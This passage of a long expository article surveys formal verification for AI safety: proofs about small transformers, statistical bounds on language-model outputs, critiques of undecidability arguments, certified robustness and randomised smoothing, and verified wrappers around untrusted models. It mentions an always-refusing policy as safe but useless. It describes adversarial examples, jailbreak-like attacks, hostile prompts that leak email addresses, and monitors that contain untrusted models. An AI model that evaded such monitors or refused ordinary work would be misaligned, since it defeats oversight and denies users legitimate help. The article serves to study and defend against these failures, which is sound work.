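This explanation suggests a shorter proof. Because attention averages, a model that is right on sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) must also be right on sequences that mix them. Checking only these simpler sequences, and assuming the worst possible order of numbers in each, takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than before. The check guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

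Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out lowers accuracy as much as possible. One family of these proofs cut the computation by another factor of 16, but guaranteed only 70% accuracy. The guarantee was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, so its tightness also measures how good the explanation is.

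The main obstacle was that small errors compound. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They could not find a short argument that the errors would cancel, and they suspect that often none exists. The problem could be much worse in a deeper network. If each layer can double an error, thirty layers can multiply it by about a billion.

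Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) bounds the accuracy of networks that learn a generalised form of addition. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the correct answer's lead in a simplified model, then subtracts the largest difference between that model and the real network. If the result is positive, the real network must be right. An attempt to bound the networks' confidence in the same way failed.

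Another problem is that people had to construct each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could in principle be derived from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a more modest aim, which is to take an observation about where a transformer directs its attention on one input and prove that it also holds for all inputs in a small neighbourhood. None of this work yet comes close to a guarantee about a large language model.

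### Scale and floating-point numbers

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, says that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. One of his objections is that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully verify.

The competition results support him, and so does *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026), which reviewed 46 studies from the literature up to mid-2025 and listed scaling to large models as a persistent gap. Better tools would not be enough, because the number of inputs is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have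 to try every sequence. To do better, the verifier needs a set of inputs whose structure it can exploit.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. It examines how likely a language model's response to a single prompt is to meet a condition. The tool runs the model instead of analysing its weights. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and BEAVER uses these probabilities to build a tree of partial responses, always extending the most probable one. A program tests each completed response against the condition.

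Suppose responses with a total probability of 60% have passed the test so far, and responses with a total probability of 25% have failed. The remaining 15% is unchecked, so the chance of passing must be between 60% and 75%. Random sampling could only give an estimate. BEAVER produced bounds like these for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in about two minutes per prompt.

So Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds for statements about all prompts, but not for every useful statement about a large model. Wadhwa and colleagues cover many prompts by sampling them, which makes their conclusions about those prompts statistical. For example, they have 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile prompts in one collection give each model a more than 10% chance of leaking an email address. They also limited responses to 32 tokens, because the tree grows rapidly with length.

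Hatfield-Dodds also objects that many proofs treat a computer's floating-point numbers as real numbers, which makes their conclusions "completely irrelevant". Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders.

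Ladner and colleagues confirm that many verification algorithms assume real numbers, which has caused problems in the competition. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses the specification by up to 0.0001 still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

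Engineers can sometimes close this modelling gap. If a proof about real numbers shows that the correct answer leads by 0.5, and rounding can shift the scores by at most 0.001, then the conclusion holds for the running program. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Gross and colleagues also deal with rounding, in a separate part of their proof. "Completely irrelevant" is therefore too strong, but a proof with a very narrow margin may not apply to the real network unless the rounding error is bounded.

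### What should a language model's output satisfy?

Some conditions on a language model are easy to state. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give a way to prove that a text "overwhelms" a model, which means that the output stays the same whatever anyone adds after the text, up to a given length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer. The condition is precise because it only compares outputs with each other, so nobody has to decide which outputs are good.

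The competition's only text benchmark comes a little closer to what people want. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when somebody asks, so a chatbot has to recognise the question however it is phrased. The benchmark's designers collected such questions, generated variations of each and used a language model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing each group of variations. The specification requires a small classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. With similar boxes for medical questions, the benchmark had 1,080 cases, of which α,β-CROWN proved 418 and refuted 662.

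It is unclear what either number means for users. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof does not cover a new phrasing outside the box. The classifier only sorts questions, and the specification places no condition on the chatbot's reply.

Wadhwa and colleagues needed conditions on responses, and they chose ones that a program can check. For privacy, the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the energy company Enron. For security, code must not match any rule in an existing detector of insecure code. For toxicity, the response must score below 0.5 on a classifier called Detoxify. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the test they use.

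Detoxify is itself a trained model, so the specification includes a learned component. BEAVER certifies that, for 279 of 300 hostile prompts, a 70-billion-parameter model has more than a 10% chance of giving a response that Detoxify scores as toxic. If Detoxify misses an insult, the insult counts as harmless, and the proof is still valid.

An empty response would pass all three tests, just as the empty list counted as sorted. Gross and colleagues could rule out such tricks by measuring accuracy, because one line of code can compute the correct answer, the largest of four numbers. To rule out the empty response, Wadhwa and colleagues would need a program that decides whether an answer is useful to the person who asked.

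## Do undecidability theorems rule out verifying AI?

Verification tools that are too slow for today's language models might be fast enough for them in ten years. Some researchers argue that faster tools cannot help, because theorems about computation make advanced AI impossible to verify. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The theorems are correct, but the conclusions drawn from them often go much further than the theorems justify.

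### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily decide.

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Suppose a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it ever reveals a certain password. To find out whether M stops on w, someone could write a new program that silently runs M on w and then prints the password. This program reveals the password exactly when M stops, so the verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.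 *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the same proof for any non-trivial property.

Rice's theorem assumes that programs have unlimited memory and that a verifier must give the right answer for every one of them. It doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", or a proof about one particular program. For example, people have verified the C code of the seL4 microkernel, even though it belongs to a class of programs that the theorem covers.

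Some individual programs are hard to verify. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and reveal a password if it finds one. It will never reveal the password, but nobody could have proved that before November 2026. If the program instead searches for a contradiction in Lean's axioms, and those axioms are consistent, then Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove the program harmless. But an engineer who wants to protect a password has no reason to write either program.

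### Machines that halt

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could check everything they can do. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to neural networks. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input has L bits, a verifier can decide whether every output passes a given test by running the network on all 2ᴸ inputs, though this is hardly practical.

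Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues claim that it is. For any program M, we can write a second program that reads a number n, runs M for n steps, and reveals the password if M has stopped by then. The second program halts on every input. It keeps the password secret for all n exactly when M never stops, and no algorithm can decide in general whether M stops.

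A fixed limit on the number of steps, the same for every input, does solve the problem. A program that stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so a verifier has only finitely many cases to check. Melo and colleagues make too broad a general claim, but they suggest such a limit, particularly for AI agents, which call a language model repeatedly in a loop that might otherwise never end.

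Verifying a transformer can be decidable in theory but infeasible in practice. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a given transformer produce a given kind of output. This question is undecidable for idealised transformers, and decidable but still very hard for those with fixed-width arithmetic. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that transformers whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2^(2ᴺ), which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. The shortest input that triggers some behaviour can therefore be extremely long, and under standard assumptions any general method of checking whether such an input exists needs doubly exponential time. These results concern the worst transformers that anyone could construct and allow inputs of any length, whereas no actual model reads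 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any single, fixed, finite system. He replies to Melo and colleagues that an AI which keeps rewriting itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. This theorem too is about all such statements at once, and it does not rule out proving particular ones. People regularly prove particular statements about infinitely many finite cases, for example that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

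He also proves a version of Rice's theorem for self-modification. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. He concludes from this that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behavior no longer changes.

A small example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose each modification adds 1 to every answer a program gives, and the rule is that a program must always answer, but never with 13. A program that always answers 12 obeys the rule and its successor breaks it, so the conditions of the theorem hold. But a program that always answers 14 turns into one that always answers 15, then 16, and so on. It never stops changing, yet we can prove that it will never break the rule, because its answers start above 13 and only increase.

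Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that check a system's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs. A system can always behave well on those inputs and badly on the rest, which is a sound objection to relying on tests. He extends this objection to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program, which is how proofs about ordinary software cover every input.

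### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, meaning that no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents each action of an AI system as a string x that records the input, the output and a formal policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan proves that if a formal system proves only true statements, for all sufficiently large n it cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

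Suppose the formal system could prove such a statement. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found a proof of one, and print the x in that statement. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus a record of n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits. Since it prints x, it is a description of x shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the system proved.

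This proof is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity. The statement cannot be proved because it includes the claim K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove such claims for large n, and adding P(x) to an unprovable claim leaves it unprovable. Certifying an action does not require proving how complex it is.

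Suppose a car's policy is "drive no faster than 30 km/h", the input is an hour of noisy video, and the output is "20 km/h". The string containing the input and output has enormous complexity because of the video, but a verifier only has to check that 20 is at most 30 to prove compliance. More generally, if a program can compute whether an action complies, then a record of that computation is a proof, however complex the action. Hasan's examples of policies, such as a minimum stopping distance, are mostly of this kind.

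Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each action. This advice is sensible but conflicts with his conclusion. If a formal system could not prove that some complex action complies, the AI would have no proof in that system to attach.

### Are safe policies rare and impossible to check?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe policies (mappings from inputs to outputs) are vanishingly rare and that checking whether a policy is safe is intractable. The argument about checking is better. Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for it and unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the network verification problem of Katz and colleagues.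 The same holds if the verifier tolerates a failure rate below 1 in 2ᵐ.

Like Katz and colleagues' result, this theorem describes the worst case. Yao replies that the worst case is what matters, because a capable AI will search for the rare inputs on which it can do harm. A proof already covers those inputs, because it covers all inputs. The worst cases in the theorem are the policies for which a proof is hardest to find, and an AI does not become one of them by searching for unusual inputs. On the actual networks in the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool settled more than 90% of cases.

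The argument for rarity has more serious faults. Yao claims that, among all possible settings of a network's parameters, the robustly safe ones have zero volume, so a random choice would never hit one. The proof takes a safe network and changes its parameters in the direction that reduces its safety margin, until the margin is too small. This shows only that a large enough change can make a safe network unsafe. Yao also assumes that the margin changes continuously, so if a network's margin is larger than required, all sufficiently small changes leave it safe, and the safe settings around it have a positive volume.

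Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim that the set of safe policies has zero volume. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability of at most 1%, Yao's threshold for safety. If the set had zero volume, there should have been none. Yao wrote that a formal version of the proofs in Lean was in progress, but Lean would not have accepted the proof of this claim.

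A further calculation puts the fraction of safe policies at 1 in 2^(2ᵐ), or about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ for inputs of ten bits, but it assumes that only one policy is safe. If the rule is that the policy must not answer 1 to one particular input, half of all policies are safe. Rarity also wouldn't matter much by itself, because training doesn't choose parameters at random. Almost no strings of characters are correct sorting programs, but programmers can still write one because they don't choose strings at random.

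Yao also argues that no alignment technique works on every policy, because for any list of techniques one can construct a policy that defeats them all. This overlooks a technique that replaces every policy with one that always refuses. The theorem concerns only safety, and this technique is perfectly safe, though it is as useless as the program that returned an empty list instead of sorting.

### Building only what comes with a proof

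Rice's theorem concerns a verifier that must judge any program it is given. Designers have an easier task because they can choose which programs to build, as seL4's designers did when they shaped the kernel to suit its proof. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with a finite set of components and operations that provably preserve the desired property, and building only from those. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and the construction of each provides a proof that it has the property.

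Even Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that the hardness results are about the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He reasonably holds that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended use.

It is less clear how far the recommendation helps with language models. In Melo and colleagues' simplest example, a classifier should output a probability, and a final step guarantees this by forcing every output to lie between 0 and 1. Nobody has a comparable list of operations that preserve honesty or harmlessness. A trained model is also closer to an arbitrary program than seL4 is, because training selects for performance rather than ease of proof. Melo and colleagues leave applying their recommendation to language models for future work.

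Designers can also leave the model unverified and require a certificate for each action, as Hasan recommends. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) develops machine-checked certificates of this kind for systems built around language models. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long, and that it may have to wait while the checker works.

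He objects more strongly to supervision by another AI. He argues that a supervisor must be as general as the general AI it judges, and is then equally impossible to verify. That may apply to a supervisor that has to determine whether a system is safe without being given a proof, but checking a supplied proof is easier. The programs that confirmed Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis are far simpler than Claude and could not have found the proof.

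### Who supplies the property?

All these theorems start from a property that has already been stated. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects each output, and they say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Hasan includes a formal policy in every string. Yao assumes a function that measures the harm in any output, and Gumbau Mezquita assumes a fixed set of safe behaviours. The theorems would hold even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of harm, so they don't show whether such a definition is possible.

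Yao addresses this informally, arguing that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but would need that list to produce the examples that make the system safe. This assumes that the safety rules are as hard to list as the rest of the task. They were easier to list for the HACMS helicopter, where engineers stated them without defining what the camera software should recognise.

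In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) tries to prove that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. Young treats the truth about harm as a random variable O and the specification as another, I. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; I) is always strictly less than H(O).

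Suppose half of all actions are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit. If the specification misjudges a random tenth of both the harmful and the harmless actions, it removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. If it judges every action correctly, it removes the whole bit, and I(O; I) equals H(O). Young derives the strict inequality from the data processing inequality, but that standard result only shows that I(O; I) cannot exceed H(O). To exclude equality, Young has to assume that the concept always contains something the specification misses, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. The assumption may well be true of harm, but the evidence for it has to come from people's attempts to define harm, not from information theory.

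Young proposes building limits on a robot's speed, force and reach into its hardware, where no software error can remove them. This proposal does not depend on the theorem. Engineers can state such limits exactly and verify them without defining harm, although a robot arm that stays within them can still spill boiling water on somebody.

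## What does certified robustness guarantee?

Nobody can write a formal specification of "label photographs correctly". It would have to define which grids of numbers show a cat, and an engineer who had that definition would not need to train a classifier. Researchers instead prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. They call this property certified robustness, and they can state it formally without defining a cat. After about ten years of work, it is the best-developed substitute for a specification in machine learning, and several benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition relied on it.

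### Adversarial examples

In 2013 and 2014, teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed that an attacker can change a neural network's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. Such an image is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that these changes rarely occur by chance. The attacker has to search for them, usually with the same kind of gradient calculation that developers use for training.

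Developers first tested their defences against known attacks, but better attacks usually followed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that three later papers showed to be weaker than reported. A certificate rules out every successful attack that uses only the changes it covers, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

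Researchers define "slightly" by treating an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour, and measuring the size of a change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is straight-line distance. The ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers that changed. If an attacker changes four numbers by 0.1 each, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is 0.2 and the ℓ0 distance is 4.

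The usual score is certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within distance r of the image.

### Training for a certificate

Interval propagation gives loose bounds on most networks, but developers can train a network so that its bounds are tight. For each training image, the training program computes an interval for every label's score. It then takes the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest for all the others, and adjusts the parameters so that the right label still scores highest.

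Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. A unit that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ outputs 0.5, and so does a unit that computes x₁ alone. The first unit's output can vary by 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 in either direction, so its interval is [0, 1]. The second unit's interval is [0.4, 0.6]. Ordinary training does not favour either unit on these inputs, but certified training favours the second because its interval is narrower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that all recent state-of-the-art certified training relies on intervals like these. Training for tight bounds can make a network less capable, and with one related method many of the weights became exactly zero.

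Another approach limits the network's sensitivity by design. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between its inputs. If L = 1, moving an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 changes the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.1. In the worst case, the leading score falls by 0.1/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by 0.1 × √2. If the lead is 0.34, no move smaller than 0.34/√2, or about 0.24, can change the predicted class.

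Ordinary networks can have much larger leads but lose them over much shorter distances. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose lead on a small photograph fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24. Computing this radius takes only one run of the network.

### Randomised smoothing

Both approaches restrict the network, but randomised smoothing works with any classifier f and turns it into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g makes many copies of x and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. Then f labels the copies, and g returns the most common label.

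Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

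Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the 1% of copies with the other label all lie beyond a flat boundary that the cloud is moving straight towards. Since 99% of the cloud starts on the near side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. Any shorter move leaves the centre of the cloud, and so more than half of the copies, on the near side. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the labels is worse than this one, and that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f.

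The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, which makes the certificate statistical. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is too large. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.989, which reduces the radius in the example by less than 2%. If all 100,000 do, the lower bound is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 no certified radius can exceed about 1.9.

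Errors in a smoothing certificate come from the random noise, which the attacker does not control, so there are no images on which the certificate reliably fails. The chance of error can also be reduced without using more copies. When all 100,000 copies agree, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius by only about 5%. Both points weaken the argument in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) that even a 0.1% chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical.

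Computing time is a bigger problem. In 2019, certifying one large photograph took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. Labelling an image without certifying it needs far fewer copies (100 copies took 0.15 seconds). But g then has to abstain when the vote is close, and an attacker can make it close.

### Certified accuracy so far

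Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for ℓ2 distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The table compares Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothing results with Hu and colleagues' 2026 Lipschitz results. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten.

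| Images | Method | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
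| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The accuracies without attack are for the certified models, and they fall as the target radius grows. Smoothing needs more noise to certify a larger radius, and noise hides the details that distinguish categories. The 2019 smoothing results at radius 1 are better than the 2026 Lipschitz results, and smoothing has since improved by using diffusion models to remove the noise before f labels the image. Lipschitz certificates have the advantage of being ordinary proofs, with no chance of sampling error. Lipschitz results have also begun to improve with model size. Hu and colleagues' best ImageNet model has about two billion parameters and does better than their model with one billion.

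These radii are small. An ImageNet classifier typically takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours as input, or 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, nobody will see the difference, but the ℓ2 distance will be about 1.5.

The percentages also depend on the certifying program being correct. Tobler and colleagues, whose work Brau and colleagues describe, formally verified a certifier for Lipschitz networks and found exploitable errors in the original implementation of one such method. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius within which adversarial examples were common. A standard way of estimating the Lipschitz constant L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and, because the certificate divides by L, a radius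 that is too large.

### Changes that should change the answer

Using robustness as a substitute for a complete specification assumes that a small change to an input never alters the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They chose a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. This means that the model labels 87% of the test images correctly and provably keeps those labels however an attacker changes the pixels, by up to 0.4 each.

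One of the researchers edited 50 test digits by hand within this limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. Forty people then labelled the results. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model will still answer "3" after the image has become a 5. When the edits were automated, fewer people saw a new digit, and the model agreed with people on roughly 60% of the images.

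Robust models did worse than ordinary ones. When automated changes of this size altered people's answers, a model designed to be robust agreed with people only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended model.

A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original problem. Suppose a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Then a program could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example of each digit and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Anyone who could write down such a distance could therefore also write down the missing specification.

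Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models were robust at large distances. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, far beyond any radius in the table. The assumption is therefore usually safe for today's certificates on photographs, but only because their radii are small. Larger certified radii cover more attacks, but also more changes that should alter the answer.

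### Attackers and certified mistakes

Real attackers are seldom limited to small changes. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make invisible changes, and they found no convincing case. They observe that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers tolerate the changes. Spammers design images from scratch, and malware writers can change anything as long as the program still works. Many subtle changes are also large by the distance measures used in certification. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes most of the pixel values.

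A certificate on a single image also gives no evidence that the classifier labelled it correctly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that is perfectly robust because it gives every image the same label. Its certified accuracy would be low, since a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. But measuring certified accuracy requires images that people have already labelled, and the new images a deployed classifier receives have no such labels.

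An adversarial example can also have a certificate. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until f labels 99% of its noisy copies "speed limit". With σ = 0.5, smoothing then certifies "speed limit" within a radius of 1.16. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted people. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, and call the possible result "security theater".

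Defenders of the field reply that partial protection is better than none, and that the research is for specialists who know its limits. Cullen and colleagues agree about partial protection, but they answer that managers and customers will also hear that a model is certified, and may not know what the certificate leaves out.

If two images look identical to everyone, a classifier that labels them differently must be wrong about at least one. Stability at very small distances is therefore necessary for correctness, just as ascending order is necessary for sorting, and only a proof can establish it against every possible attack. Stability also matters when nobody is trying to fool the system, as with a medical scanner or a car's camera, because Brau and colleagues treat an adversarial example as the worst case of ordinary noise. They state that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable,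 not that it is correct, and that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

### Edits to a prompt

For text, researchers usually measure distance by counting an attacker's edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have extended Lipschitz certificates to text classifiers using this kind of distance, and their certificates take a single run of the network. The method does not carry over directly to today's language models, because standard transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed versions of attention with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks.

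Smoothing works with any architecture, but text needs a different kind of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) describes an earlier method that replaces random words with a blank marker. Suppose a prompt has 50 words, and each copy keeps five of them at random and blanks out the other 45. If an attacker replaces any three words, about 72% of the copies will keep none of the replacements, so the attack does not change them. The attack can affect at most 28% of the votes. If the winning answer had 80% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 52%, which is still a majority.

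This certificate covers every choice of three replacement words, but the model sees only five of the 50 words in each copy. If each copy kept 40 words, only 0.6% of the copies would contain none of the replacements, and the attack could reverse almost any vote. The certificate also doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, because these shift the other words' positions. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions as its noise, which suits such attacks better. *CluCERT* filters the prompt to keep its core meaning and computes the radius over the filtered text, so users must also trust the filter.

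All these methods run the model many times for each prompt. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input and calls this impractical for large models. At one second per response, 100,000 responses take about 28 hours, unless the work is split across computers. To find out how far the number of samples can be cut, the study examines how it affects the radius and the accuracy. It also tests its certificates against attacks that resemble jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training).

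Voting also requires answers that a program can count. Two copies of a prompt rarely produce the same paragraph, so someone has to sort the responses into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless" before there can be a majority.

The number of edits between two texts is an even worse guide to meaning than the distance between two images. An attacker can change almost every word of a forbidden request and keep its meaning, which puts the new version outside any practical radius. Researchers can also choose a radius too small to change what a photograph shows, but even the smallest edit to a text can reverse its meaning. Suppose an assistant correctly sends no money when a user writes "do not send the money", and a certificate guarantees the same response after the deletion of any one word. The assistant will then also send no money when the user writes "do send the money".

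## Can a verified wrapper make an untrusted model safe?

A wrapper is a small program that sits between an untrusted model and the world and blocks or replaces the model's actions. For example, a bank whose assistant might misread "do not send the money" can put a wrapper in front of its payment system to refuse any transfer the customer has not confirmed on a separate screen. The bank then does not have to prove anything about the language model. Engineers can verify the wrapper because it is short and its rule is easy to write down. The HACMS engineers used a similar strategy when they let hostile camera software run on a helicopter and relied on the partition around it.

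### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have built wrappers since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler backup controller can keep the machine safe, though it usually performs worse, and a monitor switches between the two. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup but not the advanced controller.

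Suppose the advanced controller drives a car towards a wall and the backup can only brake. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. But if the monitor checks only ten times a second, switching at 25 metres may be too late, because the advanced controller could accelerate between checks. If the engine can add at most 3 m/s every second, the monitor has to switch whenever less than about 28 metres remain. The proof then covers anything the advanced controller might do, since it relies only on the limits of the engine and the brakes.

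### Computing a shield

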